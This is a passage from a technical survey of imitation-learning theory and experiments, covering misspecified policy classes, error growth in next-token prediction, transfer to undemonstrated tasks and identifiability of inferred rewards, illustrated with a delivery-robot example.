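If the dynamics are known, the learner can use Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' first algorithm, STILE ("Scheffé tournament imitation learning"), to look for the policy whose behaviour is closest to the demonstrator's. Behaviour here means the share of time spent in each state taking each action. For each pair of candidate policies, STILE finds the test function of state and action, with values between −1 and 1, whose average differs most between the two. It then compares every candidate's averages on all these test functions with the averages in the demonstrator's recordings, and picks the candidate whose largest discrepancy is smallest.

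Suppose the best candidate is at distance Δ from the demonstrator, measured as the sum of |d^π(s, a) − d^D(s, a)| over all states and actions. With unlimited data, its discrepancy on every test is at most Δ. The winner is the candidate whose largest discrepancy is smallest, so its discrepancy on every test is also at most Δ. On the test that best separates the winner from the best candidate, both are within Δ of the demonstrator, so the two policies are within 2Δ of each other. Since the best candidate is at distance Δ from the demonstrator, the winner is within 3Δ of the demonstrator.

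With N recorded state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 3Δ/(1 − γ) plus a sampling error that shrinks as √(ln(|Π|/δ)/N). A small mismatch Δ therefore does limited harm. For example, if γ = 0.975, which corresponds to a horizon of about 40 steps, and Δ = 0.02, the first term is 2.4 out of a possible 40. The number of recordings needed for a given sampling error grows only with the logarithm of the class size |Π|.

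STILE is impractical, though, because it compares every pair of policies, and a class of 4¹⁰⁰ policies has about 10¹²⁰ pairs. The learner must also know d^π for every candidate policy, which requires knowing the dynamics.

### A good policy that the demonstrator cannot help to find

If the learner doesn't know the environment's dynamics, the demonstrator may be no help, even if it answers the learner's questions and some policy in the learner's class performs as well as the demonstrator. Gene Li's thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), proves this, building on earlier work with Zeyu Jia and others. "Agnostic" means that the class need not contain the demonstrator's policy or an optimal one.

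In a version of the construction for the delivery robot, the robot passes 20 forks, turning left or right at each, and arrives in one of about a million rooms. Each room has two buttons. In one secret room, one button delivers the parcel and the other ends the trip in failure. In every other room, both buttons call a lift that takes the robot to one of about four million lobbies at random. Each lobby has two doors. Only one leads to the mailroom, and which one it is varies between lobbies without any pattern.

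The operator knows the correct door in every lobby and the correct button in the secret room, and so always succeeds. Each policy in the robot's class is a fixed sequence of 20 turns and a button, after which the robot always takes the left door. Of these roughly two million policies, one goes to the secret room, presses the correct button and always delivers. The others that reach a lobby succeed about half the time.

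Suppose the robot can ask the operator how valuable any action is. At every fork the answer is the same for left and right, because the operator can deliver the parcel from anywhere. The answers differ in the secret room, but the robot has to find that room among a million others. It could instead learn which doors are correct, but it would have to know the correct door in about two million lobbies to succeed on three quarters of its trips. Trying actions in places it chooses doesn't help much either. An operator who drove to the secret room would reveal it, but has no reason to go there because every route is equally good.

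In general, the learner needs queries in proportion to the size of the class, which can be exponential in the horizon. Doubling the number of forks roughly squares the number of queries. If the operator's policy were in the class, the AggreVaTe algorithm would succeed with on the order of H² log|Π|/ε² queries. Doubling both the horizon and the logarithm of the class size would then require only eight times as many queries.

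This doesn't contradict the guarantee for STILE, because a learner that knew the dynamics would know which room had no lift. OVI doesn't avoid the problem, because a value class that covered every arrangement of the doors would be so large that even its logarithm would be in the millions. The theorem limits what a learner can do with a given number of queries, however much computing power it has, although Espinosa-Dice and colleagues present it as a limit on computation.

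### Searching from demonstrated states

A practical guarantee therefore needs a further assumption about the class. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose *reward-agnostic policy completeness*, which requires the class to be flexible enough to improve on any of its own policies. Given a current policy π and a candidate reward r, an action's gain is how much it improves on π if π takes over afterwards. The completeness error ε_Π is the largest difference, over all π and r, between the average gain from the best action in each state the demonstrator visits and the highest average gain that a single policy in the class can achieve on those states.

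Suppose the robot can't distinguish two equally common kinds of junction. Going north gains 0.2 at one kind and nothing at the other, and going east does the reverse. A policy that takes the better direction at each junction gains 0.2, but the robot can average only 0.1, so the difference for this policy and reward is 0.1. The robot's policy class need not contain the demonstrator's policy, as long as it contains other policies that do nearly as well.

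Their second algorithm, GUITAR ("guiding imitaters with arbitrary resets"), alternates between adjusting a reward function to score the demonstrator's runs higher than the learner's and improving the policy for that reward. It improves the policy by working backwards from the last time step. At each time step, it places the learner in states the demonstrator reached at that point and picks the rule in the class that does best from there, given the rules already chosen for later time steps. Because the learner starts from demonstrated states, it doesn't have to find them by trial and error, which can take exponentially many attempts.

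With unlimited demonstrations, rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and the true reward in a class 𝓡, the loss is at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|𝓡|/n),

where ε is the error of the policy search and n is the number of rounds. For H = 40, ε_Π = 0.1, ε = 0.001, 1,000 candidate rewards and 10,000 rounds, this is 4 + 1.6 + 1.1, or 6.7 out of a possible 40. More computation reduces the last two terms but not the first.

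Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call a class approximately complete if ε_Π does not grow with the horizon. But the total reward can't exceed H, so the bound gives no information once ε_Π reaches 1. The robot can also fail in the fork example without violating the bound. If the operator's trips go through the lobbies, the robot's fixed choice of door makes ε_Π at least 1/44. Over 22 steps, the bound's first term is then at least 1/2, which is about as much as the robot loses by guessing.

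### Starting where the learner can go

Practising in the demonstrator's states is wasteful if the learner can't reach them. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get that far. Such practice can also teach the learner the wrong action. Suppose two landings look identical to the robot, but only the operator's machine can reach the upper one. Going east earns a reward of 10 on the upper landing and nothing on the lower, while going north earns 4 on the lower and nothing on the upper. A robot that practises equally on both learns to go east, and then earns nothing on the only landing it can reach. Li shows that the backward search GUITAR relies on can fail in this way in a two-step task, even if the policy class contains an optimal policy.

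Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend adding starting states from a weaker policy that the learner can actually carry out, such as imperfect demonstrations by a robot with the same body. Ideally, these states cover the ones visited by the best policy in the learner's class. Let C_B be the largest factor by which that policy visits any state more often than the weaker one does. In their analysis, M extra state-action pairs help if

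C_B(1 + √(C/(N + M))) < 1 + √(C/N),

where N is the number of pairs from the demonstrator and C = ln(|Π||𝓡|/δ). For 256 policies, 1,000 rewards, δ = 0.05, N = 50 and M = 5,000, the weaker data help if C_B is below about 1.47. As N grows, this limit falls towards 1, the smallest value C_B can have. The analysis therefore explains a benefit when demonstrations are scarce, but not the benefit of avoiding unreachable states when they are plentiful.

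The experiments showed the second benefit. In one, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The demonstrator took the upper hallway and earned a reward of 1. A barrier blocked this route for the learner, which could earn at most 0.9 by taking the lower hallway. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues collected 100,000 state-action pairs from the demonstrator and another 100,000 from a policy trained to use the lower hallway. GUITAR, which started the learner in states from the second set, was the only interactive method to solve the maze. FILTER, which starts the learner in the demonstrator's states, and a method that always starts it at the entrance both failed. In another maze task, the run ended after 50 steps, so the learner could not reach the second half. GUITAR again learned faster than FILTER.

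Other experiments changed the learner's body. They enlarged the humanoid's right thigh by 50%, its right foot by 33% and its left lower arm by 29%, and changed the range of some of its joints. They enlarged the four-legged robot's leg segments by 38%. FILTER couldn't run because the learner's body did not fit the demonstrator's poses. GUITAR learned faster than the method without special starting states, and behaviour cloning did poorly throughout.

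These tests gave GUITAR a lot of help. The extra states came from the best policy the learner could carry out, which the researchers had already trained by reinforcement learning. A designer who had such a policy would not need imitation. In the maze with the barrier, they also restricted the learned reward to the robot's horizontal position, so the learner had to match the demonstrator's progress across the maze but not its route. The results show that the choice of starting states matters, but they do not show how easily a designer could find good ones.

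### Errors that grow with the length of a text

Language models usually learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), which is behaviour cloning with maximum likelihood. When the class contains the demonstrator's policy, this method's guarantee does not depend on the horizon. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the dependence returns when the class does not contain that policy.

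Suppose each trip has 40 crossings, and the operator drives through all of them without stopping on 99% of trips. On the other 1% there is a fire drill, which the robot can't detect, and the operator stops at every crossing. The robot has two candidate policies. The first stops at each crossing with probability 0.1% and the second with probability 1%, regardless of what happened earlier. The first completes 96% of its trips without stopping and the second only 67%, so the first is much closer to the operator's usual behaviour.

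Maximum likelihood nevertheless picks the second policy. Of the 100 recorded trips, 99 are ordinary, and on those the first policy's log-likelihood is 36 units higher. On the single drill, the second policy's is 92 units higher. The second policy stops at the correct rate per crossing, but it spreads the stops over a third of all trips.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the distance between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their probability distributions over whole runs. By this measure, the second policy is about 7.5 times as far from the operator as the first. They ask how large this ratio can get for different methods, given unlimited data.

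| Method | Distance from the demonstrator, relative to the best policy in the class | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Of order H, or unlimited if candidates can give the demonstrator's actions a probability near zero | One rare run can outweigh all the others |
| Smoothed maximum likelihood | Of order H, up to logarithmic factors | Needs the demonstrator's probability for each recorded action |
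| ρ-estimator | A constant | Has to compare policies in pairs over whole runs |
| Chunked ρ-estimator | Of order H/K | Proved only for a simple model with two tokens, at a cost that rises steeply with K |

The ρ-estimator, from statistics, limits how much any one run can count. It compares two policies by the ratio of the probabilities they give to each run, and converts this ratio to a score between −1 and 1. In the example, each ordinary trip favours the first policy by 0.09 and the drill favours the second by almost 1. Over 100 trips, the scores total about 9 for the first policy and 1 for the second. The dynamics cancel out of the ratio, so unlike STILE, this method can be used without knowing them. But finding the best policy in a large class this way is impractical.

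No method that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid the factor of H in general. But in the example that proves this, the best policy's distance from the demonstrator is only 2⁻ᴴ, so even 40 times that distance is negligible for H = 40. For a simple class in which the log-probability of each token depends linearly on known features, no polynomial-time algorithm can bring the ratio close to a constant, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard. This result doesn't rule out a ratio such as √H, and it doesn't apply to learners that can see the demonstrator's probabilities.

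The chunked method partly gets around the barrier by learning K tokens at a time. With 1,000 tokens and chunks of 10, the ratio is on the order of 100 instead of 1,000, but the data and computation the method needs grow faster than exponentially with K.

### Which mismatches are benign?

The ρ-estimator needs no queries, and the number of recordings it needs grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. In Li's example, the learner needs a number of queries proportional to that size. The results differ because they measure misspecification differently. The ρ-estimator does well if some policy in the class behaves almost like the demonstrator over whole runs. In Li's example, the best policy in the class matches the demonstrator's score, but through behavior the demonstrator has no reason to show.

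Ordinary maximum likelihood can also rely on a candidate policy that behaves similarly to the demonstrator, if the candidate gives a reasonable probability to the demonstrator's rare actions. Rohatgi and colleagues express this condition with the chi-squared divergence, which becomes huge if the demonstrator does something the candidate treats as nearly impossible. An operator who sometimes varies the route does little harm if the robot's policies allow for some variation. The fire drill is harmful because the better policy gives a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰ to a whole trip of stops.

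Even a large difference in behaviour between learner and demonstrator can be harmless. Suppose a strong language model solves a problem by an advanced method 99% of the time and by an elementary one 1% of the time, and a small model can learn only the elementary method. About one in 100 recorded solutions is then useful to the small model. Zhang and colleagues show that this can make offline imitation fail even in a one-step task. If the small model instead writes its own answers and each is scored by its probability under the strong model, the elementary solution can score highest among the answers the small model can write.

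This works only if the strong model's probabilities agree with the true reward, or disagree in ways the small model can't reproduce. If the strong model gives 2% probability to an easy but wrong answer, the small model may learn that answer instead. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2023) proves guarantees for interactive learners with any policy class, but assumes access to samples from a distribution that covers the states well.

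The harm from a mismatch also depends on whether the learner can recover, which is much easier on an open floor than beside the stairwell. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that policy completeness doesn't capture this difference. They also leave open whether the demonstrator's ability to recover from a mistake is the right measure, since the learner may be unable to copy the recovery.

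## Do demonstrations of some tasks prepare a learner for others?

A company with a hundred floors may want to demonstrate deliveries on ten of them and have the robot make deliveries on the rest. Lifted rules carry over by construction if they hold on every floor, but a learner that copies actions has no such assumption built in. Researchers usually study this problem with a probability distribution over tasks. The designer draws m tasks from the distribution, and the demonstrator performs each one n times. The learner's score is its average reward on further tasks drawn from the same distribution.

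### Three kinds of novelty

Papers use "unseen task" for cases of very different difficulty. In a new instance of a known task, the job stays the same but details such as the walls, the starting point or the positions of objects change. A new task from the same family has a different goal or object that resembles the demonstrated ones, such as a peg of a new shape that must go into a matching hole. A new family requires a skill that appears in none of the demonstrations. For a robot that has only delivered parcels, mopping the floor would be a new family. The boundaries depend on how the designer describes the tasks, but a guarantee for tasks from one distribution can't cover a family that has zero probability under that distribution.

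Many standard tests don't measure how well a learner handles new conditions. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* that learners in popular benchmarks such as Atari games face the same conditions in the test as in training. Their own benchmark, Labyrinth, generates mazes and checks that none appears in both the training set and the test set. Researchers can change the walls, start and goal separately.

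Even new mazes can be too easy. If the start is always at the lower left and the goal at the upper right, most moves go up or right, and a learner can do fairly well by predicting the most common moves. On the delivery robot's floors, a policy that mostly drives north and east will often get close to the mailroom without learning anything about walls. Choosing the start and goal at random removes this shortcut.

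### Learning a shared representation

*Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an early guarantee for imitation across tasks. Each policy uses a *representation*, shared by all tasks, to turn a state into a short list of numbers. A linear rule, different for each task, then turns those numbers into action probabilities. The learner picks the representation that allows the best cloning across all the demonstrated tasks. For a new task, it keeps this representation and fits only the linear rule, so it still needs some demonstrations of that task.

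The learner has to learn the shared representation, the part that takes the most data, only once. If Φ is a finite class of candidate representations, the number of demonstrated tasks must grow with log|Φ|, but the data needed for the new task grow only with the number of actions. A learner without the other tasks needs data that grow with the larger of log|Φ| and the number of actions. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and four actions, log|Φ| is about 693, so the shared representation reduces the data for the new task by a factor of about 170, ignoring constants. This compares two upper bounds, so the actual reduction may differ. Both bounds also grow with the fourth power of the horizon.

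The guarantee assumes that one representation suits every task. If some linear rule on the best candidate representation gives the demonstrator's action a probability of at least 1 − γ in every state, the learner may still lose about H²γ, however many tasks it sees. With H = 40, γ = 0.001 and a loss of at most 1 per step, this is 1.6.

In Arora and colleagues' experiments, a simulated swimmer had to reach a different target velocity in each task. Learning a shared representation from demonstrations of more tasks always helped. But when the representation came from only two or four tasks, a learner that started from scratch did better once it had enough demonstrations of the new task. The shared representation was flawed, and the learner that used it kept it fixed, so it could not correct the flaws.

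Later results give sharper bounds. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems*, studied systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the controls. With T demonstrated tasks, N data points for each and N′ for the new task, the learner's error grows as

kn/(TN) + kc/N′,

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of state variables, c the number of controls and k the length of the representation. For n = 50, c = 2 and k = 5, the new task adds only 10 unknown numbers, whereas a full linear controller has 100.

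Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning*, extended such bounds to nonlinear representations and dropped the assumptions that every task produces similar inputs and that successive data points are independent. Both assumptions fail in control problems, where a policy determines which states it visits. Their bound includes a factor for *task diversity*, which relates the error on the new task to the average error on the demonstrated ones. If none of the demonstrated floors has a ramp, a representation that ignores slopes can fit every recording perfectly and still make errors on a floor with ramps, so no finite factor can relate the two errors.

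Cloning may also be a poor way to learn the representation. *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (2023) compares it with inverse dynamics pretraining, which predicts the action that led from one observation to the next. When all the tasks took place in the same environment, only inverse dynamics pretraining did substantially better than training from scratch. The paper's theory is that confounding can mislead cloning. For example, if the operator delivered to the west mailroom only on dark afternoons, a cloned representation might track the light. The move that takes the robot from one cell to the next is the same whatever the destination, so tracking the light doesn't help predict it.

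### Copying a search instead of a route

In the previous section, an operator with ceiling cameras always knew which corridor was blocked, so the robot never saw anyone look round the corner. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) try the opposite arrangement, in which the demonstrator sees less than the learner. A "blindfold" hides from the demonstrator details that distinguish one task from another. The recordings still contain the full observations, so the blindfold changes only the behaviour that the learner copies.

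Suppose eight rooms open off a corridor, and on each floor the mailroom is one of them. An operator who can see the floor plan drives the robot straight to the mailroom. One who can see only the area around the robot searches the rooms in order until it finds the mailroom, entering 4.5 rooms on average.

Suppose the demonstrations cover three floors, with the mailroom in rooms 2, 5 and 7 respectively. The first operator's recordings contain three routes and no visits to the other five rooms. If the mailroom on a new floor is in room 4, a robot trained on these recordings has to work out from three examples how the picture of a floor determines the route. The second operator's recordings contain 11 cases of leaving an empty room and three of stopping at the mailroom. A robot that copies this behaviour enters rooms 1, 2 and 3 on the new floor, leaves each of them and delivers the parcel in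 room 4. The policy therefore needs a memory of which rooms it has tried.

### What the bound says

Zisselman and colleagues prove an upper bound on the learner's average loss, measured against the best policy for each task. If the total reward of a run is at most R, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the loss is at most a constant times

RH · [ E_D + E_opt + √(I |A| ln(|A|/δ) / m) + ln(|Π|m/δ) / n ].

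The factor RH allows for a mistake at any of the H steps that costs the whole reward.

| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| E_D | How often the demonstrator departs from an optimal policy | A better demonstrator |
| E_opt | How often the learned policy departs from the recordings | Better training |
| √(I \|A\| ln(\|A\|/δ) / m) | Extra errors on undemonstrated tasks | More tasks, or a demonstrator who uses less information about the task |
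| ln(\|Π\|m/δ) / n | Errors on new runs of the demonstrated tasks | More demonstrations per task |

The quantity I is the mutual information between the task and the internal state from which the demonstrator chooses actions, which measures how much that state reveals about the task. With eight equally likely rooms, the operator with the floor plan uses 3 bits from the start, while the other operator starts with none and gains information only by ruling out rooms. Because the term depends on I/m, cutting I to a quarter reduces it as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. Extra demonstrations on the same floors do not reduce it.

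Using little information is not enough by itself. An operator who always drives north uses none, but E_D is then large. Searching keeps E_D small if only success counts, because an operator who finds the mailroom in time gets the full reward however many rooms they tried. Searching loses some reward if every move is penalized. Zisselman and colleagues argue that this loss is modest, citing a bound on E_D that grows with log H. But E_D is an error rate and cannot exceed 1, so a bound that grows with H is weak support for their claim.

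The theorem assumes a deterministic demonstrator, a policy class that contains the demonstrator's policy, and finitely many actions. The constant in front is also a difficulty, because it depends on the training data and the learned policy. To simplify it, Zisselman and colleagues assume that the task and the action together determine the demonstrator's internal state. This may not hold in a search, where an operator can make the same move on the same floor before and after ruling out several rooms.

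The bound is also far too weak to predict results. With four actions, a limit of 500 steps, 2 bits of task information and δ = 0.05, the third term falls below R only after about six million demonstrated tasks, even with a constant of 1. The theorem gives a reason to expect blindfolding to help, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments with far fewer tasks.

### Mazes and pegs

The first experiments used two games from Procgen, a collection of video games that generates new levels automatically. In one, a mouse must find cheese in a maze. Ordinary players saw the whole maze, while blindfolded players saw only the mouse's immediate surroundings. The researchers kept only successful runs and trained the same kind of network, one with memory, on each group's recordings. Finding the cheese scores 10. The table gives average scores on new mazes and, for comparison, an earlier result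 in which a trained program gave the demonstrations.

| Demonstrator | Training mazes | Recorded runs | Recorded steps | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary players | 100 | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Ordinary players, more runs | 100 | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded players | 100 | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |
| Trained program | 200 | 15,385 | 1,000,000 | 4.46 |

Blindfolded players take longer to find the cheese, so their recordings contain more steps. The extra data does not explain the difference, because adding more runs by ordinary players barely raised the score (second row). In a larger experiment with 200 training levels, both kinds of policy came close to the maximum score on those levels, so the difference was in how well they did on other levels. The pattern was the same in the second game, where the player must also collect keys for coloured locks. Both games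 tested the policies on new instances of a known task.

In the other experiment, a real robot arm inserted pegs into tightly matching holes. People demonstrated two to five of the ten shapes by remote control, 400 times each. For blindfolded demonstrators, software masked the hole in the camera images. They had to find the right angle by trial and error, so they took 1.2 to 2.8 times as many steps, depending on the shape. In 24 attempts per shape, the policies trained on blindfolded demonstrations did better on every shape, including those in the training set.

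Zisselman and colleagues also checked whether the kind of blindfold matters by adding random noise to the images instead of masking the hole. They trained on a square and a star and tested on a plus sign and an ellipse.

| Blindfold | Success of the demonstrators | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
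| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Masked hole | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

A crude blindfold worked nearly as well as a tailored one, but too much noise made the demonstrators fail and removed most of the benefit. Zisselman and colleagues have no rule for finding the right amount of noise in advance. The pegs are new tasks from the same closely related family, since feeling for the right angle works for every shape. The theorem does not cover this experiment because the arm's movements are continuous.

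Searching makes demonstrations more varied, and that variety may lower success on tasks the learner already knows. *OneDemo* (2026) describes a system that generates many robot demonstrations from a single one. On nine known tasks, its demonstrations covered the same range of object positions as an existing dataset, DexMimicGen, but the movements varied less. Policies cloned from the OneDemo demonstrations succeeded more often on all nine. The two datasets may differ in other ways, so uniform movements may not be the reason. Still, the result suggests that a company whose robot will only ever work on demonstrated tasks has little reason to blindfold its operators.

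### When planning needs fewer episodes than imitation

A blindfolded demonstrator gives the learner a way to find out what a new task requires. Another approach is to learn how the world works and compute a separate plan for each task. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares this approach with imitation on C tasks that share their dynamics but have different rewards. Each learner has K episodes. The imitation learner uses them for optimal demonstrations, an average of K/C per task. The planner gets no demonstrations and uses its episodes to explore and estimate the dynamics. It then plans for each task using that task's reward, which it can evaluate.

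For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the planner comes within ε of the best policy on every task after a number of episodes of order

H⁵S²A/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The number of tasks does not appear, because every transition the planner observes is useful for all of them. An imitation learner needs at least on the order of HSC/ε episodes for some sets of tasks, because a demonstration shows the right actions for only one task.

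The proof uses an extreme case in which the robot stays in whichever cell it starts in, and each cell has one correct action, chosen at random for each task. Seeing the correct action in one cell for one task gives no information about any other cell or task. With 100 cells, four actions, 40 steps, 1,000 tasks and ten demonstrations per task, any imitation learner loses at least 11 points out of 40 on average. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the lower bound on the average loss falls to about 1.1 points.

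The planner needs fewer episodes than the imitation learner once C exceeds roughly H⁴SA/ε. For the delivery robot's floor with ε = 2, this is about 500 million tasks, ignoring constants. The true crossover may come much sooner, because the comparison uses an upper bound on the episodes the planner needs and a lower bound on the episodes the imitation learner needs. Zhang, Huang and Du consider imitation the better choice when there are few tasks and many states.

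The planner has an advantage because it can score any action in any task, not because it knows the dynamics. In the extreme case the robot never moves, so knowing the dynamics would not help the imitation learner. If the planner had to estimate each task's reward from its own experience, and the rewards had nothing in common, it would face the same lower bound as the imitation learner. The theorem therefore measures the value of a reliable way to recognise success in a new task. In practice, this could be a vision-language model that detects from an image whether the can is in the basket. It could also be a reward inferred from demonstrations, but only if that reward remains correct in the new setting.

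A second theorem removes this advantage by giving neither learner the reward function. It assumes instead that the reward is a simple function of known features of the state, the action and the task. The planner estimates this function from observed rewards and can then plan for any task. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Moothedath, 2026) proves a related result for reinforcement learning, where the rewards of all the tasks share a low-dimensional structure. An imitation learner has to represent the best action directly as a function of the task. This can be much harder because, as in the example with the ten lights, the policy can be complicated even when the reward or value is simple. In Zhang, Huang and Du's example, the best action switches 2A times as the task gradually changes. If the imitation learner scores actions with a polynomial of degree below A in the task's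 features, it cannot represent that many switches, however many demonstrations it has.

### Robots on undemonstrated tasks

Zhang, Huang and Du's planner for real robots uses pictures instead of tables. A vision-language model proposes a movement, such as lifting the gripper above a basket. A video model then predicts what the cameras would show if the robot made that movement. The vision-language model checks the prediction, corrects obvious errors such as a collision with the rim, and picks the best of several similar movements.

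The table compares the planner's success rates with those of π0.5 and Cosmos-Policy, two general robot policies trained by imitation. It also includes the same vision-language model without the predicted pictures.

| Test | π0.5 | Cosmos-Policy | Planner without predictions | Full planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two demonstrated tasks in a row | 9.6% | 2.4% | 42% | 72% |
| Objects in new positions | 1.7% | 0% | 37.7% | 82% |
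| New simulated tasks | 10% | 2% | 40% | 78% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 0% | 0% | 10% | 65% |

When two tasks followed each other, the imitation policies often completed the first and then stopped, because no demonstration showed how to get from the end of one task to the start of the next. When the objects moved, the policies often reached for the old positions. The planner still used imitation for short skills such as grasping. In the test with new positions, it learned these skills from five demonstrations per task, while the imitation policies used more than 40.

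The planner's inventors ran all these tests, and the tests on new tasks gave it an advantage. Before the new simulated tasks, the vision-language model made 50 exploratory attempts. The planner used these to improve its predictions, and the imitation policies trained on the same attempts. A failed attempt still shows the planner what an action does, but a policy that copies it learns the wrong behaviour. The planner also came first when the imitation policies skipped this extra training. On the real robot, it learned from ten failed attempts and then succeeded in 26 of 40 trials.

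Imitation can do better than these figures suggest when the family of tasks is narrow. Fu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Multitask DAgger*, trained a single policy in simulation to open 11 drawers, using demonstrations from programs that were each trained on one drawer. In each round, the method collected more demonstrations for the drawers on which the policy was struggling or improving fastest. On a real drawer that the policy had never seen, it succeeded in eight of 15 attempts, compared with two for behaviour cloning and two for ordinary DAgger, which used equal numbers of demonstrations per drawer. The sample is small and covers only one new drawer. The researchers also counted a partial opening as a success for the new drawer but not for the familiar one, so the success rates on the two drawers (53% and 60%) aren't comparable.

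A cloned policy can also take a description of the task as input. In *Neural Operators for Multi-Task Control and Adaptation*, SeWell, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to turn sample values of the function that defines a task, such as the cost of being at various points on a map, into a policy. The network learned by copying an optimal solver on many tasks. It then handled new tasks of the same kind without further demonstrations, but was less accurate on tasks unlike those in training. If the new task's cost could be computed, the researchers could adjust the network without any demonstrations, so being able to score a new task helps imitation learners too.

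The next table sorts the tests by what was new in them.

| Test | What was new | Kind of novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen maze (Zisselman and colleagues) | Walls and goal | New instance | 6.4 out of 10 with a blindfold, 3.4 without |
| Object positions (Zhang, Huang and Du) | Layout | New instance | 82% for the planner, at most 1.7% for imitation |
| Pegs (Zisselman and colleagues) | Shape | Same family | 96–100% with a masked hole, 17–20% without |
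| Drawer (Fu and colleagues) | Drawer | Same family | 53% with targeted demonstrations, 13% for plain cloning |
| Two tasks in a row (Zhang, Huang and Du) | Combination | Same family | 72% for the planner, at most 9.6% for imitation |
| New simulated tasks (Zhang, Huang and Du) | Goal, objects and surroundings | Same family | 78% for the planner, at most 10% for imitation |

The tasks in the last row come closest to a new family, but placing a can and stacking a cube both still consist of picking something up and putting it somewhere. None of the tests required a kind of skill that nobody had demonstrated. Contrary to what the labels suggest, the imitation policies did worse on familiar tasks in new positions than on new tasks, so a change in an object's position can be harder for a cloned policy than a change of goal.

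If transfer is unreliable, it may be simpler to demonstrate every task. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) describes a robot that learned 1,000 everyday tasks, with more than 400 objects, from one demonstration of each. Collecting the demonstrations took less than 24 hours, or under a minute and a half per task. The robot retrieves a suitable stored demonstration and reuses it, and the researchers tested it in 2,200 trials. Since every task had its own demonstration, the result is little evidence about undemonstrated tasks, but there is much less need for transfer when demonstrations are this quick to collect.

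### Safe behaviour is harder to transfer

A learner that performs new tasks as well as the demonstrator may still perform them less safely. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) compared learners that copied a safe demonstrator with learners that copied one who ignored safety. A safe demonstrator avoids forbidden states, copes with disturbances, or does both.

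A proposed explanation is that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than the shortest route does. Suppose the mailroom moves one cell to the east. The shortest route needs only one extra move. If the robot must also keep well away from the stairwell, the best route may switch from one side of the stairwell to the other, which changes most of the moves. A learner that has seen only a few mailroom positions can easily guess the extra move, but not the switch to the other side of the stairwell.

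Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for linear systems in which the task sets the penalty for each deviation from the target. They use the Lipschitz constant to measure how sharply the best controller can change when the task changes slightly. Under some technical conditions, this constant can be arbitrarily larger for a controller that must withstand the worst possible disturbances than for one that ignores them. Earlier theory links a large Lipschitz constant to poor generalisation. The problem remains even if the learner copies the safe demonstrator perfectly on every demonstrated task.

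The same pattern appeared in three experiments. One used a linear system like the one in the theorem, and another used a simulated quadcopter that flew to different destinations. The third used a LLaMA-3.2 language model fine-tuned on demonstrations of office tasks in customer-management software. Some situations were marked as high-risk, and the safe demonstrator avoided them and dealt with problems that arose. In all three experiments, the learner copied both demonstrators about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks from the same family it copied the safe one much less accurately than the other.

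This fits the theory behind the blindfold, since hiding information makes the demonstrator's behaviour depend less on the task, while safety requirements can make it depend more. It also suggests that more demonstrations of the same few tasks will not be enough to make a language-model agent safe on others. Slutzky and colleagues recommend looking for descriptions of tasks and dangers that simplify the connection between them.

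The experiments measure how far the learner's actions differ from the demonstrator's, rather than its reward, because safety requirements also change how much reward a policy can earn. A larger difference does not always mean more accidents, since straying from the demonstrated route is far more dangerous beside a stairwell than in an open corridor.

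## Can a goal inferred in one environment be used in another?

The main hope behind inverse reinforcement learning is that an inferred reward will still be useful in new environments where copying the demonstrator's actions fails. Its usefulness there depends on how well the demonstrations determine the reward.

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm and the weighted vote for single-step questions can match the demonstrator without finding the true reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the reward function in the 2004 algorithm as a classifier that separates the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. On a new floor, the learner has no demonstrated behaviour to match, so it needs a reward that correctly scores routes it has never been shown.

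The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. It includes the true reward, but also a reward of zero everywhere. An inferred reward transfers to a new environment if its best policy there is also best, or nearly best, under the true reward.

### Two rewards and a new wall

Suppose a small floor has four cells in a square, with the loading bay in the south-west and the mailroom in the north-east. The wheels never slip, and a run ends on arrival or after 40 steps. The operator sometimes drives north then east, and sometimes east then north. The table gives two rewards that explain this behaviour. Both assign −1 to every move not listed.

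| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| East from the north-west cell into the mailroom | 9 | 9 |
| East from the loading bay | −1 | 5 |
| North from the south-east cell into the mailroom | 9 | 3 |
| West from the south-east cell, back to the bay | −1 | −7 |

Both routes earn 8 under either reward, and driving to the south-east cell and back subtracts 2 under either. The operator's trips therefore cannot show which reward is right.

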